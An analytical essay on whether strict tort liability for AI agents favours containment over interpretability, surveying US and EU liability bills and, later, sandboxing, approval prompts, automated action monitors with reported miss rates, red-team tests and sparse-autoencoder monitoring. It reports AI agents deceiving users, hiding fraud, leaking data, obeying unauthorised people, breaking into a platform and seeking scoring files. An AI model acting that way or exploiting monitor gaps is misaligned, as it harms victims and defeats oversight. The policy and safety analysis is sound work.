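# Whether strict liability for AI agents rewards containment over understanding

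## The claim and the terms it needs

Tort law is the part of civil law that determines when someone who has caused harm must pay for it. As companies hand more work to AI agents, legislators and legal scholars are debating which tort rule should apply when an agent injures a person who never had any dealings with the company. One option is strict liability, under which whoever causes a harm pays for it, however careful they were. A firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to spend money on preventing them. An AI developer can spend that money on restricting what its agents do or on finding out why they do it. Whether strict liability encourages developers to favour restriction is an open question.

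An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step human direction. The developer is the firm that trains the model behind the agent, and the deployer is the business that puts the agent to use. Sometimes one company is both.

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) gives an example of the harm at issue in *The case for AI liability*. A user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides the easiest way is to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or personal details, and steal the recipients' identities. It hides what it is doing, so a reasonably careful user would neither prevent the fraud nor notice it. The victims have lost money, the user is innocent, and the developer is the obvious party left to sue. The case raises the question of what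 precautions the developer could have taken.

One option is a tighter sandbox, a closed environment from which the agent can reach only what the developer allows. For an agent that looks for customers by email, this might mean capping emails to strangers or requiring a human to approve every new web domain. Sandboxes, permission limits and deliberate cuts to a model's abilities are all forms of containment, which limits what an agent can reach or do without requiring anyone to know why it acts as it does. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats to agents and defences against them, describes an extreme case, a design that encloses an unverified AI controller and still offers provable assurances of safety, whatever model is inside. That design is for continuous control systems, which are much more orderly than an email account. The survey also notes that sandboxing can slow a system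 down and make it less useful. For example, an agent that cannot write to strangers will struggle to find customers.

The developer could also have paid for a study of the model's internals. Interpretability methods use these internals to find out what a model represents and why it acts. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this research often requires full access to a model's weights, the learned numbers that fix its behaviour. The developer has that access, but most outsiders do not. Suppose its researchers had studied the model as it planned a business in a test, and had found that it represented the emails as fraud and was acting to keep the user from finding out. That fault would need a different repair from a crude idea of marketing. The developer might have retrained the model, held back the release, or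 looked for the same internal pattern in later use. A developer's understanding of its agent is its knowledge of this kind. A study that produces such knowledge lowers harm only through what the developer does with the findings.

The developer can also buy insurance, paying a premium so that the insurer covers damages up to some limit. This does nothing to prevent the fraud unless the insurer makes cover or price depend on precautions. Some advocates of strict liability want insurance to be compulsory. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* proposes insurance requirements that grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

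### The liability rules

Negligence is the default in American law, so a person who causes harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in their place. Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. A sober driver who kept to the limit and watched the road usually owes nothing, and the pedestrian bears the loss. The phishing victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft. Weil worries that they may not be able to, and helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to address this problem.

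Under strict liability, people are liable for the harm they cause however careful they were. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays, however well built the fence was. Courts apply the same rule to a few activities that remain dangerous even when done carefully. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, uses the example of dynamite, which miners and tunnellers need but which may throw debris somewhere unexpected whatever precautions they take. Writing after an OpenAI model under test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in the same class.

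Product liability sits between the two because it is strict for only some defects. If one lawn mower leaves the factory with a cracked blade, it has a manufacturing defect, and the maker pays for any resulting injury without proof of fault. If every mower in the range lacks a blade guard, the defect is in the design, and the maker generally pays only if it could reasonably have made the mower safer. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains that most bad outputs from AI systems come from training, so courts usually treat them as design defects. A developer in a product liability case would therefore often face something close to a negligence inquiry.

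Scholars disagree about how far strict liability should extend to AI. Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, reports growing support for it among tort scholars but thinks they are mistaken to apply it to all AI, since an AI-enabled treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would also apply different rules to different uses and harms. The question about containment and understanding arises wherever strict liability applies, whether to all AI or only to a few dangerous uses.

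### Care and activity levels

The standard economic case for strict liability rests on a distinction between how carefully people act and how much they do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, calls these the level of care and the level of activity. For a driver, care is watching the road and activity is miles driven. For an AI developer, care would include testing each agent and building safeguards for it, and activity would include how many agents it releases and how long they run.

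Shavell's model is short. Let x be the level of care, y the level of activity, and l(x) the expected accident loss per unit of activity, which falls as care rises. Total expected losses are then y·l(x). Let a(x, y) be what the activity is worth to the person doing it, after the trouble and expense of taking care. The net gain to society is

a(x, y) − y·l(x).

Under strict liability the injurer pays the losses, so this expression is also the injurer's payoff, and the x and y that are best for the injurer are also best for society. Under negligence, an injurer who meets the standard of care pays nothing for accidents, so the second term drops out of the injurer's payoff. The injurer then increases activity until one more unit is worth nothing to them.

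To use invented figures, suppose each carefully driven mile causes 10 cents of expected harm to pedestrians, and an idle evening drive is worth 4 cents a mile to the driver. The driver would go out under negligence but not under strict liability, which makes the driver pay the 10 cents. Shavell makes the same argument about taxi firms, which raise their fares under strict liability to cover expected accidents, so people take fewer rides.

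Shavell argues that courts don't include the level of activity in the standard of care because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and they seldom know enough to do so. Ramakrishnan thinks advocates of strict liability overstate this limit in the case of AI. On Ramakrishnan's reading, a court can treat releasing a model with a large remaining risk as negligent in itself, much as courts have held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Negligence can therefore sometimes cover the decision to do something at all, but not every decision to do more of it.

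A remark near the end of Shavell's article bears directly on interpretability. Firms choose the wrong level of activity under negligence only because courts leave it out of the standard of care, and the same problem will tend to arise with anything else courts leave out. Shavell's example, which draws on the legal scholar Richard Posner, is research into safety technology. If courts ignore how much research a firm does when they judge its care, the firm has too little reason under negligence to invest in it. A strictly liable firm gains from any research that lowers its expected payments, whether or not a court would have considered it.

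That is a point in favour of strict liability, but it depends on fairly demanding assumptions. Shavell assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk, that the legal system costs nothing to run and, for the simplest result, that victims can do little to protect themselves. Where victims' own choices matter much, neither rule leads everyone to behave as they should. Phishing comes fairly close to the case where victims can do little, because recipients can delete a suspicious message but nobody would ask them to give up email.

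### Two predictions about interpretability

Advocates of strict liability expect it to increase spending on interpretability. Weil argues that a developer who bears the full cost of harm will invest in precaution until another dollar spent prevents only a dollar of harm. Courts and regulators don't need to identify the right precautions, since the developer is best placed to do so. The measures Weil considers likely include changes to a system's architecture, testing before deployment, and more research on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and interpretability.

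*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same prediction about a broader proposal. The proposal would hold whoever deploys a model liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own, under criminal as well as civil law. The post predicts that companies would then invest significantly more in both safeguards and interpretability, because paperwork showing that they had followed a process would no longer protect them. A commenter adds a reason to expect developers to learn more about risks. Under negligence, a developer who studies a risk and releases the model anyway has produced evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to study the risk. No-fault liability would remove that reason, because the case would no longer depend on fault.

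The contrary claim starts from a feature that Porcaro counts as an advantage: judges and juries would no longer have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was. If nobody in court examines what a developer knew, the developer gains nothing there from knowing more. Two developers whose agents each cause a million dollars of harm owe the same amount, even if one has spent years studying its model and the other has never studied its own at all. Developers will therefore, the argument goes, spend their money on whatever reduces claims against them soonest, which is containment. A cap on outgoing emails works on the day an engineer installs it, while a research programme may take years and may find nothing that anyone can use.

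Ramakrishnan argues part of this more carefully. A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but receives only some of the benefit, since much of it goes to users and the public. When a restriction blocks harmful and useful behaviour together, the developer saves the whole cost of the harm and loses only its own share of the benefit. Ramakrishnan's example is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it may train the model to "clam up" far more often than is good for people. A general subsidy for AI development would not fix this, because even a heavily subsidised developer would still save money by blocking that answer.

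This is a strong argument that strict liability can produce too much containment, but it doesn't show that strict liability can produce too little understanding. A developer that restricts its model too heavily might still spend the right amount on studying it. It might even study the model more, hoping to learn which restrictions it could safely lift so that it could sell a less restricted version.

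### What would count as a bias

Under strict liability, a court gives a developer no credit for what it knows about its agent, but it gives none for an ineffective sandbox either. If an interpretability study leads to a repair that prevents a fraud, the developer avoids the same damages as it would if a sandbox had prevented that fraud. Disregarding the developer's knowledge is therefore not enough to make strict liability reward containment over understanding.

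Spending most of the safety budget on containment doesn't prove anything either. If containment is the cheaper way to prevent most harm, society would want developers to spend that way. The standard has to be what would be best for society, and Shavell's measure is adequate here: the benefits of the activity, minus accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. Benefits count no matter who receives them, including a user who gets a useful answer about a medicine and a rival firm that learns from a published finding.

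By that measure, strict liability rewards containment over understanding if it leads developers to spend both more on containment and less on understanding than would be best for society. Suppose the best plan is to spend $60 million on containment and $40 million on interpretability. A developer that responds to strict liability by spending $80 million on containment and $20 million on interpretability shows the bias. One that spends $30 million on containment and $20 million on interpretability spends too little on both, which is a different problem with different remedies.

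Bias here is measured against the best outcome, and negligence may fall short of that outcome too. Strict liability could leave interpretability underfunded but still lead to more funding for it than negligence would. The claim of bias would then be true but would give no reason to prefer negligence.

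## What liability rules ask about the developer

How much a developer's knowledge matters in court depends on what the victim has to prove. Suppose the people whose identities the phishing agent stole sue the developer. Under one kind of rule, they would have to show only that the agent caused their loss. Under others, they would have to show that the model was defective or that the developer was careless. The case could also depend on whether the developer knew of the danger or had installed a safeguard that the statute names.

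Legislators and advocates have drafted bills that use each of these tests, and many bills combine several. Bills labelled "strict" often still make liability depend on the developer's care or knowledge, through a definition or defence later in the text.

### American law today

For now, victims in the United States mostly have to sue under laws that weren't written for AI agents. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core dispute is whether companies should be strictly liable for what their agents do or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. In its example, someone in Australia wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. Their agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took another customer's place.

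American hacking law is poorly suited to AI agents that act on their own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for such agents. In the same article, Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that nobody might be responsible under existing law.

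Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, has more confidence in older law. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Ohm pointed to state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices as ways to hold AI companies to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability. That proposal would cover developers and deployers for deaths and serious physical injuries tied to AI-related cyber incidents, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The phishing victims would therefore still have to rely on other law.

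People who sue an AI developer mostly have to rely on negligence. They could use product liability only if a court treated the model as a product, and courts are unsure whether to do so, as the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with risks from advanced technology, points out. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, the judge ruled that a chatbot app could count as a product and let claims about its design proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The judge did not decide whether the design was defective.

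The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Taken alone, that remark describes strict liability. Existing law seldom imposes strict liability, so in practice, under the administration's position, courts would usually examine how careful the developer was.

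The White House has persuaded AI executives to sign a safety commitment that President Trump called "morally binding". Roll Call reports that the commitment sets out layers of controls and audits for companies to adopt. American courts often accept an industry's own practices as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a plaintiff could cite the commitment against a company that signed it and then skipped the controls, even though it isn't a statute.

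California's AB 316 stops a defendant sued under existing law from escaping liability by blaming the AI's autonomy. The defendant can still argue that it took ordinary care or that the harm was unforeseeable, as the website Humanoid Liability explains. The statute is therefore compatible with an ordinary negligence rule, under which a developer's own test results would help show whether it could have foreseen the harm.

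Some federal drafts would also keep the focus on care. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described another draft that combined a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models. That draft would override state AI laws, so a state's strict liability rule might not survive.

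### Liability for harm alone

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Targeted News Service, which carried her announcement, describes the act as a discussion draft, a text that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Under such a rule, the phishing victims would not need to identify a precaution that the developer neglected.

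A second strict liability proposal applies only to catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), published in July 2026, is a model bill for state legislatures to adopt. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier AI models an abnormally dangerous activity, the class that includes blasting with dynamite. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent".

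To count as catastrophic, harm from a model must reach at least one of these levels:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else whose loss would debilitate the state
- more than $1 billion of property damage in total over 12 months

A developer could become liable if deaths and injuries result from a single disaster, or if they add up through many small accidents over 12 months across all of its models.

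The bill covers only developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. It puts that number in brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. The model must also handle at least two kinds of cognitive task and be capable of causing a catastrophe. A computation threshold is easy to check, but it leaves out a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computation.

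Section 4 of the bill bars any defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that it had "characteristics of intelligence, understanding, or intent". A developer could not avoid paying by proving that it had studied the model for years and had no way to predict what happened. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives the reason that developers make the important design and safety choices inside their labs, where victims cannot see them and so cannot prove what happened.

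The same approach governs how developers divide the damages. Where one company trained a base model and another modified it, victims may recover the full amount from either, and the company that paid can then claim a contribution from the other. Under the Future of Life Institute's text, a court would set each share by how much the company's work contributed to the harm and how closely that work was connected to it, regardless of how well the company understood its model.

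The bill makes liability depend on foreseeability in only one case, when a developer publishes a model's weights and can no longer control who runs or alters the model. For the next five years, the developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm from any resulting use, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. A court would have to decide whether a sensible developer could have predicted the harm. If the developer's own safety tests had revealed the danger before release, that would be strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

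The ARCH Act would not help the phishing victims unless their case was part of a much larger catastrophe. They would keep any negligence or product liability claims they have, because the Act supplements existing law.

### Rhode Island's test of the agent's conduct

Rhode Island's SB 358 makes a developer liable, however careful it was, if its model's behaviour meets a test. The bill's companion in the state House, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), contains the full test. The model must have injured someone other than a user by doing something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind did it. Neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the model must have intended that conduct or had reason to anticipate it.

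A human who sent phishing emails and stole the recipients' identities would have committed a crime. The user who asked for a profitable business neither intended nor expected that crime, and the victims were not users. The developer would therefore be liable if the bill covers the model. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million, and certain models derived from them.

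Fraud and other intentional torts also depend on a state of mind, so a court needs a way to find one in a model. Under the bill, the court presumes that an AI system had the relevant state of mind if a human who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had it. The jury must accept this presumption unless the developer's evidence persuades them otherwise, and the developer cannot simply argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

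In testimony on a later version of the bill, Gilrein (2026) of the technology trade group TechNet argued that AI systems have no intent, knowledge or purpose, and that the presumption would make intentional torts far easier to prove. The second point is right, and seems to be the reason for the presumption. The first is less damaging, because a court can apply the test without deciding whether a model has a mind. The court only has to ask what a person behaving that way would have been thinking, and courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct.

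Because the developer can rebut the presumption, what it knew about the model's workings might decide the case, even though its care would remain irrelevant. Its researchers might persuade a jury that the agent lacked fraudulent intent by showing from the model's internals that it had represented the emails as ordinary marketing and had no plan to deceive anyone. A victim's lawyer could also use internal evidence to show the opposite. No court has yet tested interpretability evidence under a rule like this, and current methods may be too uncertain to convince one.

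The bill also gives developers two defences. The first applies if the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. The second applies if the model merely failed at a task in a way that would not be a tort or crime for a human, such as writing a dull advertisement that loses a shop customers. Both defences largely restate the main test in reverse, and their chief effect is to put the burden of proof on the developer.

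A committee held SB 358 for further study in March 2025, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June that year. Legislators tried again in February 2026 with H 8052. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), as the new bill was titled, dropped the size threshold and the rule limiting claims to non-users.

The 2026 bill, H 8052, also strengthened the defences by giving a developer whose model met the human standard an absolute defence to liability of any kind, including under the common law. Suppose a company knew from its own research that its driving agent had a dangerous flaw, and the agent caused a crash while driving as well as a careful human would. Under the 2025 bill, the victim could still have sued for negligence over the decision to release the agent. Under the 2026 bill, the defence would apparently have ended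 that claim. H 8052 was harsher than existing law on developers whose agents behave badly, but it would have protected some developers that knew of a danger and did not disclose it.

A committee held H 8052 for further study on 26 March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026). The bill had failed by July. Castro's *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI, crypto* (2026) includes a House bill on people injured by AI among the year's unsuccessful measures.

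### Defective products and the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate as S. 2937, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. Injured people, the US Attorney General, and state attorneys general could sue. National Law Review lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability.

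Only the last ground is called "strict", and the others require a good deal of inquiry into what the developer did. The bill's section on developers, as it appears on Congress.wiki, begins with a failure to exercise reasonable care in design. To win on design, victims would usually have to show that the developer could feasibly have built a safer alternative. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the warning rules would require the warning a reasonably prudent person would have given about foreseeable risks. It would be difficult for a developer to call a risk unforeseeable if it had already found that risk in its own research.

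Other provisions would help victims who cannot inspect a model. According to Leake & Andersson, a court could infer a design defect without proof of a specific defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and did not result solely from other causes. The phishing victims might argue that a sound business agent does not ordinarily steal identities. The developer would then have to explain what else could have caused the theft, which would be difficult if it had never studied the model.

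The AI LEAD Act lets developers choose their precautions. *One Pager AI LEAD Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary for the sponsors, emphasises that the bill prescribes no particular steps. A developer could therefore defend itself with evidence of a sandbox, an interpretability study or both. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

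The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a bill for states, lists factors for deciding whether a frontier model is defective. These include mechanisms for human control, so a developer that could show it had kept people in charge of its agent could answer at least part of a claim.

### The European Union's directive

The European Union has gone further than Congress by enacting a product liability law that covers AI. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state must pass its own law to implement it. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product, and the directive's introductory recitals treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

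Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Article 7 treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. The circumstances listed do not include the manufacturer's diligence or knowledge.

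Under Article 6, people can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, so the phishing victims would probably get nothing under the directive for their stolen money, although they could still sue under national law. Only natural persons can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim under the directive either.

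Proving a defect in a large model would still be hard, but two articles make it easier. Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once a victim shows that the claim is plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective.

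Article 10 also requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, but can show that they are likely. The recitals cite machine learning as an example of complex technology, and describe a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, and a developer that understands its model is better able to do so than one that understands it no better than the claimant does.

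Under the development-risk defence in Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs its agent on its own servers keeps that control long after release. If other scientists publish a method that would expose the defect, the developer could lose the defence for harm that happens afterwards.

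Under the recitals, courts should look to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not to what the manufacturer knew. A developer that has never examined its model's internals therefore cannot use ignorance as a defence if published methods would have found the fault. The Court of Justice interpreted the 1985 rules similarly in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), where the standard was the most advanced knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation.

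The outcome is less clear for a developer that is ahead of everyone else. Suppose its researchers find a hidden tendency to deceive, using a technique they have never published, and the company releases the agent anyway. One could argue that the defect was discoverable, since the company discovered it. One could also argue that an unpublished technique was not accessible, and that under the recitals, courts should ignore the company's own knowledge. The second reading would protect a company that knew about the danger and kept it secret. A court seems unlikely to accept that result, but the wording does not rule it out.

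The defence may not be available everywhere, because Article 18 allows member states to keep existing laws that exclude it and, on certain conditions, to exclude it for particular kinds of product.

### Rules that name a safeguard

Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy, a developer that did not reasonably restrict its models' ability to hack would be liable, according to Stanciuc. Limiting what a model can do is a form of containment, so on this description the bill bases liability on whether the developer took that precaution.

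*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the most detailed account, suggests a slightly wider test. It reports that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and expose developers to both criminal and civil liability. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

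The difference in wording could matter for interpretability. If the final text requires limits on hacking skills, a developer will have to weaken or restrict the model, but if it requires reasonable safeguards against hacking, a court might also accept a monitor that reads the model's internal states and stops the agent when it starts planning a break-in. Under either wording, a court would have to judge whether the developer had done enough, so the bill specifies a type of precaution but still depends on a standard of care.

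The test also covers what the developer knew or should have known about its agent's capabilities. A developer can learn whether its agent is able to hack by giving it hacking exercises, without learning anything about why it would choose to. Because the test includes what the developer "should have known", a developer can't escape liability by declining to run the exercises. That wording is unlikely to require research into the agent's motives.

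The bill's status is slightly uncertain. On 1 October 2026, Targeted News Service carried a press release from Hawley's office saying the senators had announced the legislation. Graham (2026) reported the same day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that they had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to.

According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some states offer a safe harbour to developers that follow practices such as the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal standards agency NIST. To use it, a developer has to show that it followed the framework. It gets no extra protection for research that goes beyond the framework.

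### Where the developer's knowledge still counts

The table arranges the main rules by what a court would have to decide.

| Rule | Main question for the court | Role of the developer's knowledge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Did the agent cause harm? | None on the reported terms | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| ARCH Act, from the Future of Life Institute | Did a frontier model cause catastrophic harm? | None, except as evidence of foreseeability when the developer has published the weights | Model bill, July 2026 |
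| Rhode Island SB 358 | Would the agent's conduct be a tort or crime if a human did it? | May help to rebut the presumption about the agent's state of mind | Died in June 2025; a 2026 successor also failed |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Was the product less safe than people are entitled to expect? | No part in the test of defect; may help to rebut presumptions | Applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
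| AI LEAD Act | Was the design or warning inadequate? | Evidence of foreseeable risks | Introduced in the Senate |
| Negligence | Did the developer take reasonable care? | Evidence of foreseeable risks | The American default |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Did the developer use reasonable safeguards against hacking? | Part of the test: it knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Announced in October 2026 |

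Only the CLAIM Act and the ARCH Act would make liability almost independent of what the developer knew, and neither is in force. As reported, the CLAIM Act would require the victim to prove only harm and its cause, and the ARCH Act would do the same for models whose weights the developer keeps private. The European directive's definition of a defect doesn't depend on the developer's knowledge, but a court may order the developer to disclose its research.

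What a developer knew could matter even in a case under the ARCH Act. The bill preserves other claims, so a victim could also sue for negligence and ask for punitive damages. American courts award these on top of compensation when the conduct was especially blameworthy, such as ignoring a known risk. The victim's lawyers would therefore have good reason to demand the developer's research files, even though they could win compensation without them.

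## What containment and interpretability do to expected harm

A developer deciding how to spend its safety budget needs to know how much harm each precaution prevents. For a single run of an agent, expected harm is roughly

p × q × D,

where p is the probability that the agent attempts something harmful, q is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and D is the damage if it does. To use invented figures, suppose the business agent attempts fraud in one run in 10,000, half of those attempts succeed, and each success costs the victims $20,000. Expected harm is then $1 a run.

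Containment mostly lowers q and D. Blocking an agent from writing to strangers prevents it from defrauding them, and limiting it to ten emails a day instead of ten thousand reduces the number of people it can defraud. An interpretability study changes none of the three numbers until the developer acts on it, for example by withdrawing the model or retraining it to lower p.

### How containment works and what it costs

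Some of the most detailed public figures on containment come from Anthropic and concern its agent Claude Code, which writes and runs software on a user's computer. Outside firms ran a few of the tests, but most of the figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

The basic form of containment is isolated execution. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that stops the agent from changing files outside its working folder and limits its network access. Internet traffic goes through a separate program that allows connections only to approved sites and prompts the user about new ones. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any program the agent starts. Both are needed because an agent with an open network connection could send out any password it could read, and one that could change any file could get around the network limit.

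Isolation can make an agent more useful as well as safer. Claude Code can work in a sandbox without asking permission at every step, and Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its internal use. But sandboxing also makes work for engineers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs wider network access breaks the isolation.

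Isolation does much less to prevent harm that passes through a channel the agent needs for its work. Anthropic warns in its documentation that any setup with outgoing network access can still leak data the agent can read. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the researchers' own), along with email, a chat service and an unrestricted command line. Twenty researchers spent two weeks probing the agents and trying to make them misbehave. Agents disclosed sensitive information and obeyed people who had no authority over them, and one disabled its own email program to try to keep a secret.

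The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' computers, but the harm came through email, chat and commands that the agents had permission to use. Tighter permissions might have prevented much of it. However, an agent that finds customers by email needs permission to email strangers, which is nearly all the phishing agent needed.

Developers can also require a person to approve sensitive actions, but this works badly when requests are frequent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. The company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects,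 so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Still, developers shouldn't assume that human approval stops most dangerous actions.

In Anthropic's alternative, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action and decides whether to block the action. This automated check stopped 89% of the commands that the testers had seen. Teams that chose to adopt it completed about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review), though they may have differed from the other teams in other ways. Inside Anthropic, the check stopped Claude from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and from deleting training jobs running on hundreds of chips.

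The check can block harmless actions or let dangerous ones through, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones, though the 17% figure came from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

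The most expensive form of containment is to withhold a capability altogether. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic decided not to sell it generally and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. That decision removed the risk of misuse by the general public, but Anthropic gave up the revenue from general sales. A cheaper approach is to release a model with classifiers, or automated filters, on top of it. According to the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, these two later models are the same underlying model, and the publicly available Fable has such classifiers.

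An outsider can check most of these measures without knowing how the model works. An inspector can read a sandbox's settings and try a forbidden action to see whether the sandbox blocks it. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack its automated check. The check missed 12% of attacks before engineers used the results to strengthen it, and 7% afterward. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models with instructions hidden in web pages and other material, and never succeeded.

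An inspector would also have to look at how customers use the product, because they can turn safeguards off. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### How researchers study a model's internals

A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. A single number usually helps represent many different things, so researchers need tools to separate them, and Anthropic used several such tools on Mythos Preview.

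One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of patterns. These patterns are called features. If h is a list of activations, the autoencoder computes how strongly each feature is present, f₁(h), f₂(h) and so on, and uses those strengths to build an approximation, ĥ. In a common version, training minimises

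‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(h).

The first term penalises errors in the approximation, and the second penalises using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them. Researchers label each feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest. Labels for Mythos Preview's features included "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass".

Anthropic used these features to monitor the model's training. Its researchers listed concepts that worried them, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and an automated pipeline found the matching features by comparing pairs of texts with and without each concept. They then sampled records of the model at work and flagged those where one of the features was stronger than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged records and removed those with innocent explanations, such as a passage of fiction about deceit. People read the most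 worrying groups. In one record, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for files about how its task would be scored.

A second tool, the activation verbalizer, is a language model that takes the activations at one token as input and describes them in plain English. The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but they can include made-up details. Anthropic's researchers therefore give weight to a concept only if it appears consistently in the descriptions, especially across several tokens.

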